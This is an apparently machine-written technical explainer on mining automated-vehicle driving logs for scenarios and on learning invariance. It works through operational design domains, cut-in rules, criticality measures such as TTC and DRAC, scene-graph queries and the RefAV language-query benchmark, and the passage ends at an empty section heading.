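# Mining driving scenarios from recorded data and learning where an automated vehicle's behaviour stays invariant

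## What scenario mining and invariance learning are for

Scenario mining and invariance learning both use recorded driving to produce evidence about an automated vehicle's safety. Scenario mining searches the recordings for stretches worth examining, such as a car pulling in too close or a type of junction the developers never planned for. Invariance learning uses the same recordings to estimate where the vehicle's behaviour is invariant. This can mean that the vehicle stays within a set of collision-free states, or that it drives the same way when something unimportant changes.

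A test fleet records more data than people can watch. One full-HD colour camera running at 30 frames a second produces about two-thirds of a terabyte of uncompressed video an hour, and a test vehicle carries several cameras as well as laser and radar sensors. Most of those hours show ordinary traffic. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) judged that validating a vehicle by the distance it has driven, the usual practice for driver assistance, is not economically acceptable at higher levels of automation, and proposed deliberately varying the vehicle's operating scenarios instead.

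Both methods start from the driving log, a time-stamped recording of a drive that holds the sensor data, the tracks of other road users, the map and the actions of the subject vehicle (the automated vehicle under assessment, which many papers call the ego vehicle). Scenario mining takes logs and either a description of what to look for or a measure of danger or oddity, and returns a list of excerpts with start and end times. Invariance learning takes many small comparisons, either between the state of traffic at one moment and a moment later, or between the vehicle's responses to the same situation with and without one condition altered. It returns either a set of states with an estimate of how rarely the vehicle leaves that set, or a list of conditions that can change without changing the driving. Unlike a mined excerpt, which records something that happened, this result is a claim about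 driving that has not happened yet, so its reliability depends on the assumptions behind it.

### The operational design domain

Either result holds only for certain driving conditions. SAE International's standard J3016 calls these conditions the operational design domain (ODD). They are the conditions for which developers specifically designed the driving system, including limits on surroundings, place and time of day, and any road or traffic features that must be present or absent. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives the example of an ODD limited to motorways, where the law bars pedestrians, and to speeds of up to 60 km/h. Shakeri treats the ODD as a subset of all the situations a road vehicle could meet. This subset may be infinite, but its written specification is a finite list of statements. If that list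 doesn't mention fog, someone mining the logs can't use it to decide whether a foggy clip lies inside the ODD.

The limits of an operational design domain (ODD) come from the vehicle. In *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins gives the examples of cameras that work poorly in low sunlight and stopping distances that grow on water or ice, and warns that a condition missing from the ODD may be left out of the safety work. An ODD also doesn't specify what the vehicle must be able to do inside it. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) therefore add competencies, such as changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of two seconds, and judge them against stated metrics. Labelling a clip "motorway, rain" is not enough to show how well the vehicle drove in those conditions.

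### Scenes, scenarios and three levels of detail

A scene is a snapshot of the road and its surroundings, the movable objects, the states of everyone taking part and the relations among them. A scenario is the development from one scene to the next over a span of time. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) adopts these definitions from earlier work, along with the caution that a scene can be complete only in simulation. In real traffic, a scene is partial, uncertain and tied to an observer's point of view. If the sensors missed a cyclist, the processed log has no track for that cyclist, so a search over tracks cannot find the cyclist.

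Menzel and colleagues distinguish three levels at which people describe scenarios. Functional scenarios use ordinary language, so that experts can discuss hazards. Logical scenarios replace the words with parameters and ranges, optionally with probability distributions and conditions linking one parameter to another. Concrete scenarios fix one value for every parameter, and only they can go directly into a test. Their own example is a car following a truck round a bend. A cut-in, with numbers made up for illustration, looks like this:

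| Level | The same cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a straight motorway, a slower car moves from the neighbouring lane into the subject vehicle's lane, close ahead of it. |
| Logical | Subject vehicle: 20–35 m/s. Other car: 15–30 m/s, always slower than the subject vehicle. Gap at the lane marking: 5–60 m. Duration of the lane change: 2–7 s. |
| Concrete | Subject vehicle: 30 m/s. Other car: 25 m/s. Gap: 20 m. Duration: 4 s. |

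Ten values for each of the four parameters allow up to 10,000 concrete scenarios, and finer steps allow arbitrarily many. Test engineers work down the table, from verbal descriptions to parameter values. In mining, the analyst works up the table, starting with concrete episodes in the log and assigning each to a logical scenario or finding that none fits.

A mined clip must be adapted before it can serve as a test. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2025) defines a concrete scenario as a piecewise continuous map C: T → S, which assigns a scene in S to each moment in T. A recording fits this definition after interpolation between samples, but it already includes the subject vehicle's response. For a test, the engineer needs a starting scene and models of the other actors, and the software under test determines how the subject vehicle responds. In the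 concrete cut-in above, the two vehicles would touch after four seconds if neither changed speed. Suppose the subject vehicle brakes after one second in the log, but after two with a new software release. The driver behind would probably have reacted differently, and the log does not show that reaction.

Neurohr and colleagues also describe a fourth level, the abstract scenario, between functional and logical scenarios. It uses formal logic to state constraints, such as that the other car ends up ahead in the same lane, without specifying how the vehicles get there. A program can check a recording against these constraints, so abstract scenarios are well suited for use as search queries.

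### Two meanings of invariance

Set invariance comes from control theory. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, start from a system whose next state depends on the present state and a disturbance:

s(t+1) = f(s(t); ω(t))

A set Φ of states is robustly forward invariant if the system, starting anywhere in Φ and meeting any disturbance ω within the stated bounds, stays in Φ at every later time. For driving, the state holds the positions and speeds of all vehicles and may include road friction or weather. The subject vehicle's software can remain a black box. Weng and colleagues pose two kinds of question about one vehicle following another. The first is whether a given claim holds, for example that the follower is safe from every starting gap above 30 metres if the lead vehicle drives by a stated rule.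 The second is what claim can be made, for example what smallest gap keeps the follower free of collisions at all speeds. Data can seldom show that a system will never leave a set, so the learned set is usually almost invariant, meaning that the chance of leaving it at the next step is at most some small number ε.

Behavioural invariance concerns what the vehicle does when a condition changes. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, define it for a function F that turns an input I into an output. A change g to the input is an invariant of F if

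F(g(I)) = F(I) for every input I.

A pedestrian detector, for instance, should produce the same output whether or not the image contains snow, and in any season. A whole vehicle never brakes in exactly the same way twice, so its behaviour can only be required to match within a tolerance.

Suppose a subject vehicle following a truck settles at a gap of 30 metres if the truck is white and 45 metres if it is red, and the gap stays between 20 and 60 metres whatever the truck does. The set of following states within that band is invariant, but the vehicle's behaviour changes with the truck's colour, which ought to make no difference. A second vehicle ignores colour but brakes late, so when the truck ahead slows hard, the gap shrinks to 5 metres whatever the truck's colour. Its behaviour is invariant to colour, but the set is not invariant for this vehicle because the gap can leave the band.

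A vehicle can have both properties and still be unsafe. Suppose it travels at 30 m/s towards a stopped truck 20 metres ahead, has no room to swerve and can brake at 8 m/s² at most. It needs 30²/(2 × 8), or about 56 metres, to stop, which is 36 metres more than it has. Full braking keeps the shortfall at 36 metres until the impact and gentler braking increases it, so the vehicle never leaves the set of states in which a crash is unavoidable. If that set includes the crash itself, the set is invariant, and the vehicle may also brake identically for every colour of truck. Weng and colleagues note this case and say that set invariance is necessary but not sufficient for safety. A safe set must also contain no collision or other failure state, and somebody has to specify which states those are.

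Behavioural invariance also depends on human judgement about which conditions should not matter. For example, a vehicle that keeps the same following distance on ice as on dry asphalt is invariant to ice, but that invariance makes it dangerous.

### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually cited as ISO 21448, gives both methods their place in safety work. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because the sensors misread the surroundings or the software makes a decision that people on the road do not expect. ISO 26262 covers faults in the electronics.

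ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios within an ODD into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list by number:

- Area 1: known and not hazardous
- Area 2: known and hazardous
- Area 3: unknown and hazardous
- Area 4: unknown and not hazardous

The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. Many papers write "safe" and "unsafe" for the same division.

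Scenario mining moves scenarios from Area 3 to Area 2. A recorded near miss that nobody has watched counts as unknown, and it belongs to Area 2 once a search has found it and an engineer has understood it. This alone does not make the road safer, because engineers still have to change the system or restrict its use to shrink Area 2. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) covers the full process in simulation. A layout that makes the navigation software violate its safety boundaries counts as an Area 3 discovery, moves to Area 2 when engineers start working on it, and reaches Area 1 after they have mitigated it and shown that the remaining risk is acceptable.

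Learning a safe set supports a claim that a whole region of states is safe, including many that appear in no log. If the claim is sound, it moves scenarios from Area 4 (unknown, not hazardous) to Area 1 (known, not hazardous) and leaves less room for Area 3 (unknown, hazardous). Tests of behavioural invariance expose failures, as mining does, but by deliberately altering conditions. None of these methods eliminates Area 3, and nobody can count the scenarios left in it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that ISO 21448 therefore requires evidence that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets a stated acceptance criterion, as well as monitoring in the field after release.

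### Samples, confidence and held-out data

Such evidence is statistical, and most guarantees for learned sets assume independent and identically distributed samples. Samples are independent when knowing one doesn't help predict another, and identically distributed when all are drawn from the same probability distribution, like throws of one die. Driving data easily break both conditions. Three hundred clips from one hour behind one truck are closer to one observation than to three hundred. Mined clips are also a biased sample by design. The search selects dangerous situations, so the share of failures among its results is not the failure rate on the road.

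Suppose a developer draws 299 scenarios independently from the traffic of the ODD and the vehicle handles every one. If its true failure rate were 1% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. The developer can therefore claim a failure rate below 1% at a confidence level of 95%. This confidence level means that if many developers collected data and computed bounds this way, at least 95% of them would get a true bound. It is not the probability that this particular vehicle is safe. A failure rate of 1% would also be far too high, and establishing a bound of one in a million at the same confidence level takes about three million independent scenarios without a failure.

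Results also depend on which data one pools. *When and How Severely* (2026) estimated, with 95% confidence intervals, how much sensor noise a driving planner tolerates in each of six scenarios. A single limit for all six was far too strict for four of them.

Held-out data are recordings that the developer keeps out of training and uses only to check the result. The developer should split the data by whole drives, since neighbouring seconds of one drive are nearly identical. Once somebody has adjusted the method in response to the check, the held-out set no longer provides an independent test. Held-out data guard against overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its training set. Salay and Czarnecki name two further dangers, that dangerous cases are rare in the data and that traffic gradually changes from what the fleet recorded. A held-out set from the same fleet and the same months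 offers little help against these, because it has the same gaps.

### The order of the work

1. Write down the ODD, label each driving log with its conditions and set some drives aside as held-out data.
2. Search the remaining logs with rules and danger measures, with descriptions in plain language, and for kinds of scenario that nobody has described.
3. Compare the collected scenarios with the ODD and fill the gaps.
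4. Learn the set of states the vehicle stays within, and work out what the data guarantee about it.
5. Change conditions that should not matter and check that the driving stays the same.
6. Estimate where the ODD ends for this vehicle, and install a runtime monitor, a program that warns during driving when the vehicle is leaving it.
7. Put the results into the safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use, and revise it after incidents.

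## Searching recorded drives with rules and danger measures

Rule-based mining turns each drive into labels, such as "braking" or "in the next lane", and searches for patterns of labels that describe a scenario. A criticality measure scores how close a situation came to a collision. It can rank the clips that a rule returns or pick out dangerous moments that match no rule. Both methods depend on the tracks of other road users, and errors in those tracks cause many of the methods' errors.

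### From a driving log to a clip

Perception software links the detections of one road user from frame to frame into a track, which gives the road user's position, heading, speed and size over time. It also places the track on a map of the lanes. The tracks have gaps and jumps. *Scenario Extraction from a Large Real-World Dataset* (Guo, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, 2023) fills the gaps by linear interpolation and smooths the speed with a fitted curve. A program then derives further signals from the cleaned tracks, such as the gap to the subject vehicle, the closing speed, the rate of turn and the distances to the lane lines.

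The program then computes each label once and reuses it in every later query, as de Gelder, Manders and colleagues proposed in *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020). For example, searches for cut-ins and sudden stops can share the label "lead vehicle".

Even "braking" needs a careful definition, because sensor noise easily triggers a test that only checks whether acceleration falls below a threshold. If a tracker samples speed ten times a second and two successive samples are wrong by 0.1 m/s in opposite directions, the error looks like an acceleration of 2 m/s². De Gelder's group instead compares the current speed with the highest speed in a short window before it. Over a one-second window, the same error amounts to only 0.2 m/s². They also require a minimum change of speed over the whole manoeuvre, which excludes small corrections.

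Guo and colleagues detect lane changes from the measured distances to the lane lines. When the subject vehicle crosses the line on its left, that line becomes the one on its right, so the distances jump. They label another car "same lane" if it lies between the subject vehicle's two lane lines. For turns at junctions, they require a total change of heading of more than 45 degrees, because a test on the rate of turn alone would miss slow turns and very quick ones.

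A rule then specifies which labels must hold, for which road user and in what order. Wherever a track satisfies the rule, the program returns an excerpt of the log from a few seconds before the match to a few seconds after it, along with the excerpt's times and the track's number.

*Technically Speaking* (2022), from the robotaxi company Motional, describes its own version. After each drive, cloud software relabels the raw sensor data without the vehicle's onboard computing limits. The resulting database holds hundreds of searchable attributes, such as the subject vehicle's distance to the lane boundary and the speed of each nearby road user.

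### One rule on one short table

People define a cut-in in different ways. *A Deep Learning Framework for Generation and Analysis of Driving Scenario Trajectories* (2020) counts only cars that come from the left lane and then stay in front for at least two seconds. *Identifying Scenarios in Field Data* (2022) allows the distance limit to grow with the subject vehicle's speed, since faster driving brings more distant vehicles into play, and adds a fixed distance within which every car qualifies. The rule below takes something from both and accepts either side. A car cuts in at time *t* if:

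- its centre was in a lane next to the subject vehicle's lane for at least the second before *t*;
- its centre is in the subject vehicle's lane at *t*;
- the gap at *t*, from the subject vehicle's front bumper to the car's rear bumper, is above zero and no more than the distance the subject vehicle covers in two seconds (or 10 m, if that is more);
- it stays in that lane, ahead of the subject vehicle, for at least two seconds after *t*.

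The program returns everything from three seconds before *t* to three seconds after. The invented recording below contains the cut-in at 30 and 25 m/s with a 20-metre gap. The lane is 3.5 m wide, so its left marking lies 1.75 m from its centre line. The offset is the other car's distance to the left of that centre line.

| Time (s) | Subject: position (m) | Subject: speed (m/s) | Other car: position (m) | Other car: speed (m/s) | Offset (m) | Gap (m) | Lane label |
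|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 35 | 25 | 3.5 | 35 | left |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 25 | 3.5 | 30 | left |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 85 | 25 | 2.7 | 25 | left |
| 3 | 90 | 30 | 110 | 25 | 1.7 | 20 | same |
| 4 | 120 | 30 | 135 | 25 | 0.8 | 15 | same |
| 5 | 149 | 28 | 160 | 25 | 0.0 | 11 | same |
| 6 | 176 | 26 | 185 | 25 | 0.0 | 9 | same |

The other car is in the left lane up to 2 s and in the subject vehicle's lane at 3 s. The gap at that moment is 20 m, below the limit of 60 m, and the car is still in that lane at 5 s. All four conditions hold, so the search returns *t* = 3 s and the clip from 0 to 6 s.

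Small tracking errors change this result. If the tracker puts the car 0.2 m too far left at 3 s, the lane label doesn't switch until 4 s. The search still finds the cut-in but records a gap of 15 m instead of 20 m. If the tracker loses the car at 4 s and gives it a new number, the first track ends one second after the lane change and the second begins when the car is already in the lane. Neither track satisfies the rule, so the search returns nothing.

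### Time to collision and required braking

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the most widely used measure, time to collision (TTC), to a 1972 work by Hayward. For one vehicle following another at constant speed, with gap *d* and speeds *v*₁ for the follower and *v*₂ for the leader, it is

TTC = *d* / (*v*₁ − *v*₂), if the follower is faster.

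In the table this gives 20/5 = 4.0 s at the lane change, then 3.0 s, 3.7 s and 9.0 s.

The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the constant braking that would bring the follower down to the leader's speed just before they touch:

DRAC = (*v*₁ − *v*₂)² / (2*d*).

In the cut-in, the required deceleration peaks at 25/30, or 0.83 m/s², one second after the lane change. If the leader is also braking and has not yet stopped, its deceleration must be added. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review that defines dozens of these measures, prints the formula for that case with a plus sign where there should be a minus. Code that uses the printed formula returns zero for every leader driving at constant speed.

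Zipfl (2025), in *Scene to Scenario*, uses a TTC of 1.5 s as the line below which a scene counts as critical. The cut-in stays well above it, and 0.83 m/s² is gentle braking. The rule therefore finds this clip and both measures put it low on the list, as they should for an ordinary cut-in. Some invented situations show where the measures go wrong:

| Situation | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | TTC (s) | DRAC (m/s²) |
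|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cut-in at 4 s | 15 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| Approaching a stationary queue at 30 m/s | 90 | 30 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Creeping up on a bumper at about 30 m/s | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Both vehicles at exactly 30 m/s | 3 | 0 | none | 0 |

The queue and the cut-in have the same TTC, although the queue requires six times the braking, more than an icy road allows. A filter at 1.5 s misses the queue. DRAC misses the car creeping up on a bumper because it is calculated as if the follower brakes at once. Neither measure flags the two cars at equal speed, but if the leader then brakes at 6 m/s², the 3-metre gap closes in one second, about the time a driver needs to react. Zipfl describes a common fix, which is to use the inverse of TTC to avoid dividing by zero, but equal speeds then give a value of zero, which means "harmless". Time headway, the time the follower takes to reach the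 leader's present position, does flag this case, at 0.1 s.

Neither car-following formula works for a pedestrian approaching the lane from the side. Suppose the subject vehicle drives at 15 m/s and is 30 m from the point where a pedestrian will enter its lane. The pedestrian is 3 m from the lane and walks towards it at 1.5 m/s, so both reach that point after two seconds. Until then, nobody is ahead of the vehicle in its lane, and the formulas return no value. Guo and colleagues handle crossings by projecting each road user's outline forward for five seconds at constant speed and rate of turn. If two outlines overlap at the same moment, they label the pair "estimated collision". They use this label in a query for pedestrians who cross a vehicle's lane on a collision course.

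Post-encroachment time (PET) is calculated after an encounter, as the time between one road user leaving the shared patch of road and the other entering it. If the pedestrian clears the vehicle's path half a second before the vehicle gets there, PET is 0.5 s, below Zipfl's threshold of 1.5 s. PET can't identify an emergency stop short of the patch, because the vehicle never enters it. DRAC would identify that case only if the software treated the pedestrian as an obstacle ahead. A search for dangerous crossings therefore needs at least two measures.

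### Scene graphs

A trajectory rule can use only data from the tracks and the map, but a scene graph can also include facts from the camera images. The graph represents one moment of traffic as a network. Each road user is a node, which can carry these facts, and each link is a relation, such as "in the same lane as" or "directly in front of".

*Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues, 2026) builds one graph per video frame. An object detector finds the road users, a tracker keeps their identities from frame to frame, and recorded positions and a detailed map correct the relations between them. A multimodal language model then uses the images to add the weather, the road surface condition and whether a school bus has its stop sign out. On a hand-checked sample, the model's F1 score, which combines misses and false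 alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.94 for weather and 0.98 for road surface. The graphs store the model's answers, so the same query always returns the same clips.

The queries are formulas in linear temporal logic, which expresses the order of events. For a cut-in from the right, the formula is

φ₁ ∧ (φ₁ U (φ₂ ∧ (φ₂ U (φ₃ ∧ F ¬φ₃)))).

Here φ₁ means that the car drives in the lane to the right within a set distance, φ₂ that it is entering the subject vehicle's lane, and φ₃ that it is directly in front within that distance. U stands for "until", ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and F for "at some later moment". The last part of the formula requires the car to stop being close in front before the log ends. The cut-in in the table above would fail this condition even with left and right exchanged, because the car is still ahead at 6 s. In short logs, the condition can exclude real cut-ins.

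The researchers ran the method on 850 fifteen-second logs from Argoverse 2, a public collection of North American driving. None of those logs shows a school bus with its stop sign extended, the situation behind a US investigation of Waymo, so they added seven dashcam clips that do. They had no independent list of the cut-ins in the logs. Their benchmark is a conventional rule applied to the tracks and maps that come with Argoverse 2, and a person checked 30 of its results. It contains 64 cut-ins from the right. The published rates work out to these counts:

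| What the scene graph contained | Cut-ins found, of 64 | False results |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images only | 18 | 28 |
| Plus recorded positions and speeds | 50 | 9 |
| Plus the detailed map | 50 | 3 |

The improvement is real, but the comparison is partly circular because the better graphs take their positions from the same tracks as the benchmark rule. The 50 matches show that the graph method can reproduce a trajectory rule, but not how well it would do on a fleet's own, noisier tracks. The poor result in the camera-only row gives an idea of the worst case.

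Ramdhan and colleagues attribute many of the misses to broken tracks. Their tracker split the tracks of 34.1% of the tracked road users into two or more pieces, and on average the longest piece covered 63.6% of the time the road user was in view. In searches for a vehicle being followed, the method often found the right moment but the wrong car, especially on streets lined with parked cars. If a match doesn't have to identify the right car, the F1 score for following within 30 m rises from 0.61 to 0.80.

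The method improves on trajectory rules mainly by handling queries that need information missing from the tracks. It found all seven clips with an extended stop sign but also wrongly flagged seven logs, so a reviewer would discard half the results. A search combining cut-ins with road surface found 48 cut-ins on dry roads, 7 on wet roads and none on snow or ice.

A graph can also leave out road users. Zipfl's graph links vehicles that follow one another, drive side by side or have crossing paths, and it captured every road user in only 79.9% of the scenes in a large set of recorded junctions. It leaves out anyone too far from a mapped lane. Some of these omissions come from tracking errors or gaps in the map, but the graph also leaves out a driver who swerves onto the pavement to avoid an obstacle, which a safety engineer would want to find.

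### Altering a recording to find near misses

Danger measures score what happened, so a clip can look calm because somebody reacted in time. *ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit that scores recorded clips and then changes them to see how much the outcome depended on a reaction.

The toolkit converts each dataset to a common format and computes three scores. The individual score covers one road user's speed relative to the limit, acceleration, waiting times and how hard its path is to predict. The interaction score combines TTC, DRAC, time headway and similar measures for pairs of road users, after capping and weighting each measure. The SafeShift score, named after an earlier project, merges both scores and gives more weight to road users near the subject vehicle and to interactions with pedestrians and cyclists. The toolkit scores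 a clip by averaging the scores of its road users.

Dividing by the number of road users can hide a dangerous moment in heavy traffic. If one road user scores 20 and 49 others score zero, the clip scores 0.4. With only four others at zero, it would score 4. To find rare dangerous moments, it helps to also sort clips by the highest individual road user's score, which the toolkit provides.

Navarro and colleagues scored 5,000 clips each from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, Argoverse 2 and nuPlan. Between 60 and 80% of the pairs they examined had a DRAC of zero. They capped the measure at 20 m/s², far harder than a car can brake, because it grows without limit as the gap shrinks. Fewer than 5% of pairs reached the cap. A pair at the cap may be a near collision or two badly placed tracks, and someone has to look at the clip to find out which.

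To test a clip, the toolkit replaces one road user's path after a set moment with straight driving at constant velocity, as if that person had stopped reacting, while everyone else follows the recording. It does this for the subject vehicle and then for each of the others, recomputing the interaction score each time. It keeps the change that raises the score most, provided it passes a threshold.

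In the cut-in table, the subject vehicle starts braking at 4 s, and the recorded clip looks harmless by both gap and TTC. Without the braking, the gap would fall to 5 m at 6 s, with a TTC of 1.0 s instead of 9.0 s, and the vehicles would collide at 7 s.

The largest qualifying change involved the subject vehicle in 34.4% of Waymo clips, 28.3% of Argoverse 2 clips and 19.7% of nuPlan clips. Changing another road user was the worst case in a further 36 to 40% of clips in each dataset. The researchers suspect that denser vehicle traffic explains the difference between datasets. Clip length may also contribute, because nuPlan's clips last 6 seconds and Waymo's 9.1, and a shorter clip may end before the altered vehicle reaches anyone. The cut-in, for example, would show no collision in a six-second clip.

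The test flags well over half of all clips, so it can't serve as a list of near misses. For example, a car approaching almost any queue would hit it without braking. The size of the increase in danger is more useful for ranking clips, as is knowing which road user was altered. If the danger appears when the subject vehicle stops reacting, its own braking or steering kept the clip safe. If it appears when another road user stops reacting, the subject vehicle was relying on that person. Neither result measures how likely the road user was to fail to react.

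### Thresholds, noise and labels

A strict threshold keeps the list short but misses real cases. For a first pass over a large archive, *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* suggests measures that overestimate danger, since these catch every critical case but also flag many harmless ones. One such measure, worst time to collision, is the shortest time in which two road users could crash, given all the movements open to them. A stricter measure can then sort the flagged cases.

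How a measure is summarised over a clip also matters. The lowest TTC ignores duration, and a single bad frame can determine it. The time spent below a threshold is less sensitive to such errors. In the cut-in, TTC stays at or below 4 s for about 2.2 s, whereas one bad frame at ten frames a second adds only 0.1 s.

To estimate how many scenarios a search missed, a reviewer has to watch a random sample of the stretches it rejected, not just the clips it returned. If 299 independent stretches contain no cut-in, the earlier calculation for failure rates gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of rejected stretches that contain one. For very rare events, 1% of the rejected stretches may be more cases than the search found.

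Many faults leave a recognisable trace in the results:

| Fault | What appears in the output |
|---|---|
| The tracker gives one car two numbers in succession | The scenario is missing, or one event appears as two short clips |
| The tracker confuses two neighbouring cars | The time is right, but the clip names the wrong car |
| The detector reports one pickup as both a car and a truck | Two vehicles overlap, with a gap of zero and DRAC at its cap |
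| Speed is noisy | There are many brief "braking" events in steady traffic |
| The map is out of date or lane lines are missing | False lane changes cluster at one place, or real ones disappear there |
| The distance limit is too tight | Many results lie just inside the limit |

Human labels help separate these faults, but people can label only a small part of a fleet's data. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their queries on 30 simulated drives, where the true scenarios are known. The queries found every instance of three scenario types with no false results. This test checks the logic of the rules, but simulated tracks lack the dropouts and identity switches of real ones. It makes sense to label a random sample of real drives by hand and use it to measure how reliable the automatic labels are.

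Motional treats its automatic offline labels as correct and compares them with what the vehicle detected on the road. If the offline software detects a pedestrian that the vehicle missed, the database records a missed object, and engineers can query for all such cases. The query does not return pedestrians that both missed.

### Hard braking and driver takeovers as triggers

Fleet operators also use events in the vehicle to find clips. Motional lists brake taps, swerves and takeovers by the safety driver as triggers. These take almost no computation and mark moments when the software or the person at the wheel detected a possible problem. Engineers can use such a moment to build a query for similar scenes, such as those where a car cuts in at the same relative position.

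Searching for braking and swerving is a poor way to find what the vehicle failed to detect. A vehicle that never detects a cyclist doesn't brake for them, so the search misses a close pass at steady speed. PET or a distance measure computed from offline tracks can still find it. A search for hard braking also returns clips in which the vehicle brakes on an empty road because it detected a phantom obstacle. Those clips are useful too, because they reveal false detections that could lead to a rear-end crash.

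Some operators use triggers or danger measures during the drive to decide what to store, which saves a lot of space. These checks have to run in real time on the vehicle's own perception. If the vehicle overlooks a cyclist and discards the recording, no later search can recover it. Engineers can estimate how often this happens by keeping a random sample of the driving that was not flagged.

Takeovers depend on the driver as well as the traffic. A cautious driver intervenes early and produces many clips of situations the vehicle would have handled, while a driver who trusts the system produces few. The takeover rate can therefore change when the drivers change, even if the software stays the same. After a takeover, the log records human driving, so engineers have to rerun the scene in simulation from just before the takeover to learn whether the vehicle would have braked in time.

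## Searching recorded drives with descriptions in plain language

In a rule-based search, somebody has to write every rule by hand, and even an ordinary cut-in took four conditions. A language model can write the rule instead. The analyst types "car accelerating while changing lanes", and the model turns the sentence into a short program that searches the tracks as a hand-written rule would. This saves a lot of work but adds a kind of error that is hard to notice, in which the program runs normally but searches for something other than what the analyst meant.

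### The RefAV benchmark

Most published systems of this kind use the benchmark from *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025), which is built on the 1,000 annotated logs of the Argoverse 2 sensor dataset. Each log lasts 15 to 20 seconds and includes camera images, laser scans, a detailed map and tracks checked by human annotators. Given a description and a log, a system must decide whether the scenario occurs in the log, find when it starts and ends, and track the road users involved (Argoverse, *AV2 2025 Scenario Mining Challenge Announcement*).

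The benchmark has 10,000 queries, each pairing a description with a log. To make them, Davidson and colleagues wrote 28 small functions, such as "turning", "changing lanes" and "in same lane". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, combined these functions into programs and described each program in a sentence. The researchers ran the programs on the annotated tracks and got more than 50,000 matches. They chose 8,000 of these for variety and added 2,000 random pairs in which the scenario doesn't occur.

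About 70% of the generated scenarios were right. One of the wrong ones, the program for "car following a bicyclist", also matched cars and bicycles travelling in opposite directions in the same lane. Annotators watched the clips and corrected the code, which took about three minutes per definition and 200 hours in all.

Only 120 of the original 10,000 queries came from people who watched the videos and wrote down what they saw. Nearly all the others began as programs made from the 28 functions, so a system with the same functions only has to recover a program that is known to exist. An engineer who searches for "driver waving a pedestrian across" can't be sure that any such program exists. The benchmark is also limited to road users within 50 metres of the subject vehicle, so it would exclude the stationary queue 90 metres ahead in the earlier comparison of danger measures.

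### From a sentence to a clip

Davidson and colleagues' own system, RefProg, gives a language model the list of functions, the categories of road user, some sample programs and the query. One of their examples is "ego vehicle following vehicle being crossed by a jaywalking pedestrian". With file paths left out, a program for it could look like this:

```
walkers    = on_road(get_objects_of_category("PEDESTRIAN"))
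jaywalkers = scenario_not(at_pedestrian_crossing)(walkers)
vehicles   = get_objects_of_category("VEHICLE")
crossed    = being_crossed_by(vehicles, jaywalkers)
ego        = get_objects_of_category("EGO_VEHICLE")
result     = following(ego, crossed)
```

Each line returns a set of tracks and the times when a condition holds for them. The first two lines keep pedestrians who are on the road and away from a crossing. The fourth keeps vehicles whose path one of these pedestrians crosses, and the last keeps the moments when the subject vehicle is following one of those vehicles.

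Suppose a log shows a pedestrian crossing the centre line of the car ahead at 6 s, 8 metres in front of it, walking at 1.25 m/s. By default, `being_crossed_by` holds until the pedestrian is 5 metres past the centre line, which is at 10 s. The car brakes and stops at 7 s. Because `following` requires both vehicles to be moving, the program returns only the interval from 6 to 7 s. RefProg then extends this to its 1.5-second minimum, but a person would probably have marked all four seconds.

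The model could instead have used `has_objects_in_relative_direction`, which checks whether something is ahead and doesn't require movement. That returns 6 to 10 s, but the function has no sideways limit by default, so it would also match a car two lanes over. If the pedestrian had crossed 12 metres in front of the car, both programs would have missed the event, because `being_crossed_by` only reaches 10 metres ahead by default. None of these problems produces an error message, but an engineer can find and fix them all by reading the program. The corrected program can then run on every new drive without the language model.

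### How the benchmark scores a result

The main score, HOTA-Temporal, measures whether a system returned the right road users at the right times. It adapts HOTA, a standard score for tracking, which Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, write as

HOTA = √(detection accuracy × association accuracy),

averaged over 19 levels of strictness about position. Detection accuracy is the number of correct positions divided by the total of correct, missed and false ones. Association accuracy is a similar fraction for whole tracks, and it falls when one road user's track breaks into pieces. A returned position more than 2 metres from the true one never counts as correct.

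For example, a 15-second log scored twice a second has 30 moments. A car cuts in, and the scenario lasts from moment 11 to 20. The system returns the right car in the right positions, but from moment 13 to 22. It has 8 correct positions, 2 missed and 2 false, so detection accuracy and association accuracy are both 8/12, and HOTA-Temporal is 67 out of 100. If the car's track number also changes after moment 16, association accuracy drops to 0.37 and the score to 49. If the system returns the wrong car, the score is zero.

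Timestamp balanced accuracy only measures whether the system detected when the scenario was happening. In the example, it marked 8 of the 10 scenario moments (80%) and correctly left out 18 of the other 20 (90%), which average to a score of 85. It would score the same if it had identified the wrong car at those moments. A system that marks every moment scores 50.

The evaluation software calculates these scores for each description and averages them. For each description, it tries ten confidence thresholds and keeps the one with the highest HOTA. This requires the correct answers, so results on unlabelled drives will probably be somewhat worse.

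### Applying vision-language models directly

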